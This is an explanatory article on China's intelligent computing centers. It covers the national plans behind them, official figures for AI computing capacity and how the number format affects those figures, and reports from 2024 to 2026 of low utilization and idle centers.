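# Intelligent computing centers (智算中心): China's AI computing hubs, their reported capacity and their under-use

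## What is an intelligent computing center, and which official plans led to them?

An intelligent computing center (智算中心, short for 智能计算中心) is a data center built around AI chips that supplies computing for training and running AI models. Since 2020, local governments, state telecom operators and technology firms in China have built these centers under a series of national plans. The central government also publishes a national total for AI computing, which it calls intelligent computing capacity (智能算力). This total includes AI chips outside the centers. Officials report it in EFLOPS, a unit equal to 10^18 floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts.

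The centers' official capacity figures are growing very fast, yet Chinese journalists have reported since 2024 that many centers stand idle. Both have drawn attention abroad, where people cite them in arguments about whether US limits on chip exports to China work.

English texts use several names for the same facilities. Translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, write "intelligent computing centers", Asia Times has used "smart computing centers", and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, writes "AI computing centers". In Chinese, the short form 智算 can refer to either the centers or the national total, so readers of headlines have to check which one a number describes.

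### Three kinds of computing center

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sorts computing centers into general-purpose data centers, intelligent computing centers and supercomputing centers. These categories appear in the glossary of its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023).

A general data center runs websites, databases and business software, mostly on central processing units (CPUs), which switch easily between different tasks. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, so an intelligent computing center adds accelerator chips to the CPUs for that work. MIIT names graphics processing units (GPUs), field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, whose circuits the owner can reconfigure) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, which are designed for one type of task). In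 its 2020 planning guide for such centers, *智能计算中心规划建设指南*, the State Information Center (国家信息中心) put the speed of accelerators at 10 to 100 times that of a conventional processor.

Supercomputing centers often use accelerators too, but they differ from intelligent computing centers in the number format they mainly use. A climate model repeats its calculation over many time steps and rounding errors build up, so scientists usually compute in FP64, a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant digits. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding, so developers train them mostly in 16-bit formats such as FP16, which keeps about three digits, or in even shorter ones. The same chip performs more operations per second in a shorter format, so a supercomputer and an AI cluster with the same advertised speed can be very different machines.

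The last two rows of this table follow a 2020 comparison by the State Information Center, which calls the first kind a "cloud data center".

| | General data center | Supercomputing center | Intelligent computing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | CPUs | CPUs, often with accelerators | GPUs, FPGAs or ASICs alongside CPUs |
| Usual number format | Varies; much of the work is not floating-point | FP64 | FP16 or shorter, with FP32 for some steps |
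| Typical work | Business applications of companies and governments | Basic science, weather, engineering simulation | AI applications such as language processing and self-driving cars |
| Who pays and who runs it | Large firms or governments invest; companies run it for profit | Government research bodies do both | Government invests; a company builds and operates |

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. The State Information Center advised cities with large data centers that use a lot of power to convert them by adding GPUs, and a converted center belongs in two of the table's columns. Any count of "intelligent computing centers" therefore depends on who classifies them.

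### How the term entered policy in 2020

On 20 April 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, held a briefing to define "new infrastructure", which many people hoped would bring economic growth. *China Defines 'New Infrastructure' to Boost Economy* (Shen, 2020) reported that the NDRC's Wu Hao divided it into three parts: information infrastructure, such as 5G networks; older infrastructure upgraded with digital technology, such as smart transport; and research facilities. Asia Times listed data centers and "smart computing centers" among the technologies that the NDRC named, and the commission put them under information infrastructure. The same year, the NDRC announced a plan for about ten regional data center clusters and intelligent computing centers across the country.

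Local governments quickly adopted the vocabulary. Chongqing, a city-province of some 30 million people, published its own list of projects on 18 June 2020, two months after the briefing. *重庆市新型基础设施重大项目建设行动方案(2020—2022年)* (重庆市人民政府, 2020) uses the NDRC's three parts and makes "intelligent computing" one of seven fields of investment.

What such a center should contain and who should pay for it remained open until 17 November 2020, when the State Information Center, a research institute under the NDRC, launched its planning guide with Inspur, a Chinese server maker, at a smart-city conference in Shanghai (环球网, *《智能计算中心规划建设指南》正式发布*, 2020). The full text followed in December. The guide, whose copyright Inspur shares, credits the company with proposing the concept of the 智算中心 in April 2020, the same month as the NDRC briefing. It gives no day, so it is uncertain which came first.

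The State Information Center defined an intelligent computing center as a new kind of public infrastructure, based on the latest AI theory and a leading AI computing architecture, that provides computing, data and algorithm services for AI applications. It described the center's work in four steps. Servers with AI chips "produce" computing power. Fast networks and storage "aggregate" the servers into clusters. Scheduling software pools the chips, divides the pool into standard units and assigns them to users. Finally, software tools "release" the power by turning it into trained models and services that customers can use. The State Information Center compared these services to utilities such as water and electricity.

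The proposed business model follows from that comparison. Government should be the investor, because the center is a public good and because private or foreign capital might otherwise gain a monopoly over it. A company should build the center and, after the city has accepted the work, operate it under contract. The State Information Center wanted that company to be a technical leader in its industry and under state control. It offered three ways to arrange the money:

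- The city pays for everything from its budget and owns the result.
- City and company found a joint project company, in which the government holds control.
- The city applies for a national pilot project, and central and local government share the cost.

Under the first arrangement, the city alone bears the risk of too few customers, while the builder has already sold its equipment. Inspur sells the servers that such centers need, and the guide calls AI servers the "core and foundation" of producing computing power and urges governments to buy them on a large scale. Its technical account may still be right, but the guide, the founding document of the field, was in part a supplier's case for its own product, published under the name of a state institute.

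Beijing's city government uses a much simpler definition. Its official glossary of data center terms, *名词解释*, describes an intelligent computing center as infrastructure that supplies intelligent computing capacity from server clusters built with GPUs, FPGAs and similar chips. The uses it lists include data mining and the development, training and running of AI models. The definition does not require a data-sharing platform or an industrial ecosystem, or that the center be public, so a private company's GPU cluster qualifies, though it would not under the guide's definition. MIIT's 2023 definition falls between the two. It also starts with the chips but adds that a center should provide data and algorithms as well as computing.

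### The national plans, 2021 to 2026

MIIT issued the first of the relevant plans on 14 July 2021, a three-year program for "new-type data centers" covering 2021 to 2023. According to *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展* (Yang 杨, 2021), it was the first to set a target for computing power; earlier targets had concerned the size of data centers. MIIT wanted more than 120 EFLOPS nationwide by the end of 2021 and more than 200 by the end of 2023, with over 70% of it in designated national hubs. "High-performance" computing, which included AI, graphics and physical simulation, was to reach only 10% of the total. MIIT also wanted average utilization to pass 55% by the end of 2021 and 60% by the end of 2023. The government's glossary defines utilization as the share of racks in use, so a rack of idle servers would count as used.

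In February 2022 the NDRC and three other central bodies started East Data, West Computing (东数西算), a program to concentrate data centers in eight hub regions. Demand for computing is greatest in the rich coastal provinces, while the west has cheaper land and more spare energy. Work that tolerates some delay, such as storing archives or training a model, can move west over fast fiber links, while work that needs an instant answer stays near its users. Four hubs are close to large populations: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院, CAICT), linked the program in its *数据中心白皮书* (2022) to the national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, which had called for hubs and data center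 clusters. East Data, West Computing applies to data centers of every kind, but it gave poorer inland provinces an official reason to seek AI computing projects, and later limits on building elsewhere made a place in a hub more valuable.

Intelligent computing centers received a national target of their own in October 2023. MIIT issued the action plan for computing infrastructure with five other bodies: the cyberspace administration, the education ministry, the health commission, the central bank and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. MIIT set yearly steps:

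| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Share of intelligent computing | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Number of intelligent computing centers | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The 2025 figures imply about 105 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. The aim of fifty centers was modest, since *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2022), by 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT), counted nearly 20 in operation and more than 20 under construction in 2021. The plan directed new intelligent computing centers to the western hubs and to places with an established AI industry. It also asked for stronger justification of new projects in regions where fewer than half of the racks were in use, which suggests that officials saw a risk of overbuilding before the largest wave of AI projects arrived.

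In 2025 the ministry turned to the quality of the facilities. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), dated 18 February, opened a "challenge campaign" that listed 22 technologies the ministry wanted by 2026 and invited companies and research institutes to compete for support in developing them. One task was to build a platform for models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The platform had to be able to train on a ten-thousand-card cluster (more than 10,000 AI chips) for at least 30 days without interruption, with at least 95% of that time spent on effective training. Such runs are difficult because any chip can fail and the network between the chips can become a bottleneck. Another plan from the same year, *算力互联互通行动计划*, called for common standards and identifiers by 2026 and a basic nationwide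 connection of public computing resources by 2028, so that a customer in one city could find and use available chips in another.

The current plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), is dated 7 September 2026 and covers the information and communications industry from 2026 to 2030. In it, MIIT sets a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. That is slightly more than a sixfold increase, or about 44% a year. The 9,800 EFLOPS can't be compared directly with the 300 EFLOPS in the 2023 plan, because the ministry did not use the same number format to rate chips in all its plans.

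News reports often cite this goal alongside 3.8 trillion yuan of investment, which China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) converts to $566 billion. That sum covers all information infrastructure, including mobile base stations and fiber networks, not just AI, and is only slightly larger than the 3.7 trillion yuan of the previous five years. According to a note in the plan, it comprises spending by the main telecom operators and the larger internet companies; the note does not mention city governments. To meet the capacity goal with a nearly flat total, a larger share of the money has to go to computing, or each yuan has to buy far more computing. Both will probably happen, since the operators have been moving money from 5G to computing since 2023.

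MIIT also calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 and more cards, and for greater efforts to make facilities work with Chinese-made chips. The headline of a report by the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026), says there will be more and more 100,000-card clusters, but the plan gives no number for them. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, though this count doesn't show whether each facility can use all its chips on a single model. The new list of main targets no longer includes a target for the number of intelligent computing centers.

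### Who builds the centers, and why

None of these plans obliged a particular city to build. The money came from three groups, whose spending in 2024 the Chinese magazine *Caijing* tried to add up. ChinaTalk relayed the results in English:

| Builders | What *Caijing* counted | Amount (yuan) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | Projected capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in 2024 | Over 130 billion | ByteDance and Huawei, which publish no such data |
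| State telecom operators | Planned computing investment in 2024: China Mobile 47.5 billion, China Telecom 37 billion | 84.5 billion | China Unicom |
| Local governments and state-owned firms | At least 30 tenders for AI computing centers up to 16 October 2024 | At least 27.5 billion | Any project that *Caijing* did not find |

The rows measure different things, since a technology firm's capital spending includes land and ordinary servers, a telecom operator's plan is an intention, and a tender is a contract on offer. Their order of size is still informative. The city-sponsored centers described in the 2020 guide account for the smallest sum, averaging about 900 million yuan per project. Most of the money came from companies that build for their own services or rent out computing as a business. Local governments still started many small projects, with 30 tenders in under ten months compared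 with a national target of 40 centers in total for that year.

The telecom operators fall between the other two groups because they are commercial companies that the state owns and expects to carry out its plans. The effect is visible in China Mobile's tenders for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, or between roughly 36,000 and 74,000 chips. By some accounts, 85% of the computing infrastructure that the company built in 2024 relied on domestic chips. China Daily reported that by September 2026 it had contracted AI data centers with a combined power of more than 7 gigawatts.

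Intelligent computing centers appealed to local officials largely because a single building project could show investment, new industry and loyalty to national priorities. The State Information Center also promised that a center would draw AI companies to the city, help its factories modernize and give small firms cheap access to AI. It cited a McKinsey forecast that AI would add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to China's growth, but the forecast covered AI in the whole economy and is not evidence of what an additional computing center would do for its city. According to ChinaTalk, which draws on the Chinese reports, many companies and local governments also assumed during the AI boom that owning GPUs was enough to make a profit.

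Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze in Jiangxi province, is an example of this reasoning. Zhang and Xu (张 and 徐, 2026), in a promotional newspaper feature, describe how the city supports its Poyang Lake intelligent computing center and the companies it hopes to attract there. Jiujiang subsidizes computing and electricity and has set up a 2 billion yuan industry fund, of which it had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. Its selling point is plentiful electricity. The article presents the center as the start of a cycle in which power supports computing, computing attracts industry, and industry pays for more power.

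Such a cycle needs customers. In its 2020 guide, the State Information Center expected strong demand in only two types of city: those of at least medium size that could serve the surrounding region, and those that already had the people, money and technology for an AI industry. To avoid blind investment, it told governments to establish who would use a center, how large its market was and how the investment would pay off before they chose a design or a builder.

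## How much AI computing capacity does China report, and what does the figure measure?

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, attribute the figure to Xie Cun, a bureau chief at MIIT. In effect, it measures how many operations per second all the country's AI chips could perform together if they ran at peak speed and were never idle.

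Two agencies publish totals for China's AI computing capacity. One of them, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), reports its total in EFLOPS. The total was 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, according to 周 and 唐's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), which also gives the number format, FP16. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) has the ministry's figure for June 2025.

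The National Data Administration (NDA), which the government set up in 2023 to coordinate data infrastructure, reports computing capacity in PFLOPS, each a thousandth of an EFLOPS. Its figures appear in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and 高 and 向's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) adds a figure from a speech by Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development. Every row below is a national total for AI computing only.

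| Date | Announced by | EFLOPS | Number format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | Not stated | Huanqiu |
| Announced 28 August 2025 | NDA | 780 | Not stated | Xinhua |
| End of 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | Not stated | Global Times |
| End of March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | Not stated | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| End of June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | FP16 | 周 and 唐 |
| End of June 2026 | Hu Jianbo | 2,400 | Not stated | Internet Info Agency |
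| End of July 2026 | NDA | 2,450 | FP16 | 高 and 向 |
| End of September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | Not stated | 周 and 赵 |

MIIT's figures probably all use FP16, although few of the announcements name a number format. The ministry reported growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185, so it treats the two figures as comparable.

However, the agencies' figures do not form a single series. They were about 1% apart in the summer of 2025, but for June 2026 Hu's figure is 10% above MIIT's. Hu's figure comes from a single news item about a speech, but it fits the NDA's July total much better than MIIT's figure does. Each agency also has its own monitoring system, and the NDA's covered only 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS it reported for July. The other 1,000 must come from another source, perhaps operators' own reports. Growth rates are therefore most reliable when calculated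 from two figures from the same agency.

Growth is also uneven from quarter to quarter. An increase of 146% to 2,592 EFLOPS implies about 1,054 at the end of September 2025. Capacity would then have risen by some 270 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2025, by about 540 in the fourth, and by about 300 in each of the next two. Many projects may have opened just before the end of the year, or officials may have started to count facilities they had missed before. In the second case, part of the 177% reflects more complete counting.

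An unofficial estimate gives some reason to suspect this. The journalist 谷 reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. The official total for the end of 2025 was 53% above that forecast, though a construction boom could also explain the gap.

### Why older totals do not fit the series

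Earlier Chinese totals are far smaller. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) cites an MIIT figure of 140 EFLOPS for 2021, and the 2023 action plan set a target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025. That target differs in both scope and number format from the 2,185 EFLOPS figure for June 2026, so comparing the two does not show that China exceeded the target sevenfold.

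MIIT's 2023 plan defines computing power as the sum of general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. The 300 EFLOPS figure therefore included ordinary web servers and weather-forecasting supercomputers, and only about 105 EFLOPS of it was for AI. The newer series counts only AI capacity.

The plan does not name a number format, so the evidence on format is less direct. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defense institute, gives the target as 300 EFLOPS in FP32, the 32-bit format. The plan's glossary supports this reading, because it equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. A Tianhe-2A has a peak speed of roughly 0.1 EFLOPS in FP64 and 0.2 in FP32, so five of them reach one EFLOPS only in FP32.

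There is no single rate for converting FP16 capacity to FP32. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, has special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and these run a shortened version of FP32 at half their FP16 speed. Full FP32 has to run on the chip's ordinary circuits, at about one-fifteenth of that FP16 speed. If all of China's AI chips had the same speed ratios as the H100, the 1,590 EFLOPS of late 2025 would equal about 800 EFLOPS of shortened FP32 or 108 EFLOPS of full FP32. The first figure is many times China's 105-EFLOPS target for AI and the second barely meets it, but the plan does not give a conversion rule.

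### How CAICT estimates its totals

CAICT also publishes a total of its own, which it estimates from sales. For each of the last six years, it multiplies the number of servers shipped by the average speed of a server in that year, and then adds up the results:

capacity = sum over six years of (servers shipped × average speed)

CAICT estimates capacity from six years of server shipments, counting general servers and AI servers separately. It chose six years because asset allocation standards generally set that as a server's service life. For supercomputers, it relies on public rankings and manufacturers' data. In 2021 the method gave 95 EFLOPS of general computing, 104 of AI computing and 3 of supercomputing, or 202 in all. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) gives FP32 as the common format. That first edition counted shipments of accelerator chips instead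 of AI servers, so CAICT's own series has a small break.

The method leaves out personal computers, phones and small edge devices, which process data where it is produced, as well as everything in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It counts servers whether or not they are switched on, so one in a warehouse adds as much as one in a busy data center. It also excludes seven-year-old servers, even if they still run.

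Totals based on shipments are much higher than totals for data centers. For 2023, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025) gives 230 EFLOPS for computing infrastructure and 435 for all the equipment manufacturers had shipped. AI made up two-thirds of the larger figure, or about 290 EFLOPS. MIIT's plan for the same year implied 55 EFLOPS of AI computing, a quarter of its 220-EFLOPS target. Some of this fivefold difference may come from servers in companies' own machine rooms, and some from the conversion to FP32.

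### The "6,000 times" story

*China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by The Star in April 2026, got its headline figure by comparing speeds measured in different number formats. It compared the 1,882 EFLOPS that MIIT had just announced with China's computing power in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.31 EFLOPS. The fastest Chinese machine on the list is below 0.1 EFLOPS, so 0.31 is probably the combined speed of all the Chinese machines on it.

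The Top500 is not an estimate of China's AI computing. Operators enter their machines voluntarily, and Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced ones. The list also ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of equations in FP64, whereas MIIT's total is in FP16 and includes AI chips that nobody would enter in a supercomputer ranking. MIIT had already published a figure of 788 EFLOPS the previous August, and IDC's forecast for 2025 was more than half of the new figure, so this computing power was not "dark".

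The article warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 by the Top500's standard. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the range corresponds to dividing by about 16 and by about 8. Dividing by 16 is reasonable for an H100, which is about 15 times faster in FP16 than in FP64. Other AI chips have almost no FP64 circuits, and the ratio is nearly 150 for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Even 120 EFLOPS may therefore be too high. It would still be almost 400 times the speed of the listed machines, mainly because so little of China's computing appears in the Top500.

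### What the capacity amounts to in H100 chips

A more useful unit for comparing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs about 0.99 PFLOPS in "dense" FP16, where the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Chinese announcements don't specify which speed they add up, so the unofficial conversions below assume the dense one and divide the reported capacity by 0.99 PFLOPS.

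| Capacity | PFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo's AI center, early 2023 | 100 | About 100 |
| China, June 2025 | 788,000 | 0.8 million |
| China, June 2026 | 2,185,000 | 2.2 million |
| China, September 2026 | 2,592,000 | 2.6 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800,000 | 9.9 million |

Gu (2023) reported in *Intelligent computing a new engine driving China's digital economy* that the coastal city of Ningbo had opened a center with 100 PFLOPS at half precision (FP16). About a hundred H100s, which fit into about a dozen servers, would provide that much. Gu also described an Alibaba Cloud data center in Hebei province with 12 EFLOPS of AI computing, 120 times as much, but did not specify the format. A count of "intelligent computing centers" that treats the two as equal is a poor guide to capacity.

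China's 2.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in June 2026 represent a larger number of physical chips, because much of the country's hardware is slower than an H100.

### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed is how fast a chip calculates when it never has to wait for data. In practice, fetching data from memory often takes longer than the calculation. When a chatbot answers a single user, the chips read the model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word, so memory speed limits how fast they can answer. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak FP16 speed, so it counts as about a seventh of an H100 when capacity is reported in H100-equivalents. But its memory is larger and faster, so it can match the H100 at this kind of work.

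Training depends heavily on the connections between chips. Thousands of chips work on parts of the same model and have to exchange results after every step, so a slow network leaves them idle. Software also matters, because a chip runs fast only when programs divide the work to suit its design. Two clusters with the same total EFLOPS can therefore take very different times to train the same model.

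The national total also doesn't show whether the chips are in one place. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) concludes that training a large general-purpose model from scratch takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, with a combined speed measured in EFLOPS. A center with a few hundred PFLOPS is enough to run models, adapt them, or train small ones with up to tens of billions of parameters. About 22,000 centers the size of Ningbo's would equal China's June 2026 total, but none could train a leading model alone.

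For this reason, counts of large sites usefully supplement the total. The NDA's annual report listed 42 large intelligent computing clusters at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, whose article gives no minimum size. TechNode reported 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each by mid-2026. *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (刘, 2026) gives the same count for the end of September, although national capacity had grown by 19% since June. The new chips may have gone into existing large facilities or into smaller ones, or officials may not have updated the count.

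Working chips are not necessarily available to outside customers. At the end of 2025, the national platform for sharing computing power could assign work to 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the total. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a "utilization" of 71.4%, but this is the share of racks in use and does not measure how busy the chips are.

### How fast capacity would have to grow by 2030

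MIIT's goal of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 is about 4.5 times China's capacity in June 2026. To reach it in four and a half years, capacity has to grow by about 40% a year, compared with 177% in the year to June 2026. From September 2026, the required rate is 37%. If capacity kept growing at September's annual rate of 146%, China would pass the target in early 2028.

In absolute terms, however, growth has to speed up slightly. China added about 1,400 EFLOPS between June 2025 and June 2026, and the target requires almost 1,700 a year from then on. Builders will have to install more than that because they must also replace chips that wear out or become obsolete. The percentage growth rate falls mainly because the base is now so large.

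Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, which co-organized the conference that 刘 covered, expects a similar total of nearly 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, with 85% of it used for inference (running trained models). Memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does, so by then a total measured in peak FP16 operations may be an even poorer guide to how much AI service China can supply.

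## How much of the capacity stands idle, and why?

Estimates of how much of China's computing capacity is in use range from 20% to 71%, largely because they measure different things. The lower estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and cover AI centers or centers backed by local governments. The highest is an official figure from June 2026 that covers racks in all types of computing facilities.

### What "utilization" can mean

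Suppose a new center has 125 racks (the frames that hold servers) and has filled 100 of them with 1,600 AI chips. In its first month, customers rent 640 of the chips around the clock but run programs on them only half the time. While a program runs, the chips work at 40% of their peak speed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 100 of 125 racks | 80% |
| Card-hours sold (one card-hour is one chip for one hour) | 640 of 1,600 chips | 40% |
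| New capacity without customers | 960 of 1,600 chips | 60% |
| Card-hours in which a program runs | Half of the 40% sold | 20% |
| Speed of the running chips, compared with their peak | Given | 40% |
| Work done, compared with the center's peak | 40% of 20% | 8% |

The owner could truthfully report a utilization of 80%, and a critic could truthfully answer that it is 20%.

Utilization well below 100% can also be good. In training, "model FLOPS utilization" is the share of the hardware's peak speed that a model uses. CAICT surveyed operators in 2025 and rated 40% to 50% on this measure as very good. The Chinese technology site TMTPost considers 40% to 60% utilization reasonable for a public cloud, which needs spare machines for busy hours.

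### The reported figures

Most of the commonly cited figures come from a few reports. ChinaTalk repeated TMTPost's estimate in English. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes an investigation by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review. Reuters (2025) spoke to people in the industry, and 周 and 唐 reported MIIT's figure.

| Period | Figure | Measure | Facilities | Source |
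|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 32% in use | Card-hours | Intelligent computing centers | TMTPost, in ChinaTalk |
| March 2025 | Up to 80% unused | Not defined | Newly built computing resources | Chinese outlets, in AIwire |
| July 2025 | 20% to 30% in use | Not defined | Mainly centers with local government backing | Four people, in Reuters |
| June 2026 | 71.4% in use | Racks | All computing facilities | MIIT, in 周 and 唐 |

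The most precise estimate comes from TMTPost, which counted 560 million card-hours in use out of 1.7 billion that the centers supplied. Over the 4,368 hours of that half-year, this equals about 390,000 chips, of which about 128,000 were in use on average. TMTPost's figure probably covers only a small part of the country's chips, since the market research firm IDC, cited by CAICT, counted more than 2.7 million accelerator chips sold in China in 2024 alone. It is unclear whether "in use" means rented or running.

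The 80% figure is much weaker evidence. It is the highest estimate, as "up to" indicates, and it covers only new capacity, including centers that had barely opened. Chen also reported that developers had announced more than 500 projects by 2024 and completed at least 150, so many of the 500 had no chips that could stand idle. The think tank CCID Consulting counted more than 250 centers built or under construction in June 2024, according to *Tech war* (Che, 2024).

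Reuters attributed its utilization range of 20% to 30% to four anonymous sources and did not define utilization. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article from an Australian policy institute, applies the same range to some western data centers and contrasts it with the government's 60% goal. MIIT's 2021 plan set that goal for rack use, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall if Reuters' sources meant chips.

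TMTPost gave another low figure, "under 5%", for the use of computing equipment that organizations keep for themselves. That figure probably has little to do with AI chips, because Che attributes a very similar one to the State Information Center for the use of ordinary processors (CPUs) in private servers. TMTPost also noted that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which both sell cloud services, had urged the government to move more AI computing to the cloud.

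CAICT, the ministry's own think tank, gave no national average in November 2025, but it wrote that use varied widely and that centers led by local governments or state investment platforms lagged in particular. It also chose some successful centers as models. Ningbo's center had reported use above 80% since it opened in January 2023, and one in Lichuan, a small inland city, had filled 80% of its capacity within three months. CAICT did not define either rate. Ningbo's center is also small, with the computing power of about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips when it opened, so a few dozen customers could fill it.

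MIIT's 71.4% is the share of racks in use (上架率), not the share of chips in use, and 周 and 唐 give no separate rate for AI centers. TMTPost put average rack occupancy below 60% in late 2024, so occupancy has probably risen since. But an owner can raise occupancy by installing servers that nobody rents.

### Why so many centers lacked customers

The boom began with a real shortage. In 2023 dozens of Chinese companies set out to train language models while US export controls limited the supply of chips. A planner at one large technology firm said the firm had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official price. Such prices attracted buyers with no experience of AI or data centers. According to AIwire, many of these buyers wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. One engineer told TMTPost that speculators had put their chips into "a random data center" without solving problems such as stability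 and fault tolerance.

State investment in intelligent computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters review of government procurement documents. Demand for training was already slowing by the time most of this money arrived. In the first part of 2025 the state invested another 12.4 billion yuan, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west. Project cancellations also rose, from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the following 18 months.

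Local officials had reasons to build even without customers. A new center added to regional GDP, and The Strategist reports that local governments competed for projects with subsidies, tax benefits and lower rents. Shaanxi, which is not one of the national data center hubs, built 22 large data centers hoping to become one. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing power. Suppliers also had a motive, since they made their money when a center bought its equipment. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center warned that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans. His institute had published the 2020 guide to such centers with a server maker.

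#### Size and distance

HSBC analyst Helen Fang told Che that the idle centers tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Remote centers have trouble finding skilled staff and local customers, and sending large amounts of data to them costs money.

Network delay is a less convincing explanation. The Strategist argues that western centers are too far away to run AI models for eastern users. But according to CAICT, text chat tolerates a delay of about 50 milliseconds, spoken conversation with a robot 100, and image or video generation 200. CAICT also reported that by early 2025 the network had largely achieved delays of 20 milliseconds between the national hubs. The project manager quoted by Reuters said that many remote facilities still missed that target. Both can be true, because a hub can have a fast connection while a center elsewhere in the region does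 not. A well-connected western center could therefore serve many AI applications if it had the right chips and customers.

Most of the capacity is in the east rather than the more remote west. ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) puts the east's share of China's AI computing at 55.9% in June 2026 and the west's at 32.6%.

#### "Fake" and "pseudo" clusters

Many owners had enough chips on paper to train a large model but could not use them together. An Lin, who directs a research center at Alibaba Cloud, distinguishes three kinds of "ten-thousand-card cluster":

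- In a fake cluster (假万卡集群), a company owns 10,000 chips but has spread them over several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
- In a pseudo cluster (伪万卡集群), the chips are in one data center, but groups of them work on different models.
- In a true cluster (真万卡集群), all the chips can train a single model together.

A true cluster needs a very fast network and software that keeps a training run going when chips fail. Many buyers in 2023 and 2024 had neither.

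A pseudo cluster can still be fully used for several smaller models. CAICT estimates that 90% of training tasks consist of adapting or training models with fewer than about ten billion parameters, for which a small center is enough. But an owner who had planned to rent 10,000 chips to one model developer now had to find many small customers, which takes sales staff and technical support. Better networks may also make scattered chips more useful. In a trial by China Unicom, computers up to 300 kilometers apart trained a model together with at least 95% of the effective computing power of a single cluster.

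#### Domestic chips

Officials often expected government-backed centers to buy Chinese chips. A 2024 *Caijing* article described these chips as "usable" but not yet "good to use". Most AI developers had written their programs for Nvidia's software, and CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) still describes the cost of rewriting code for another maker's chips as a major obstacle. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that domestic chips worked only with certain models. Centers that mixed several brands of chip had even more trouble combining them into a large cluster.

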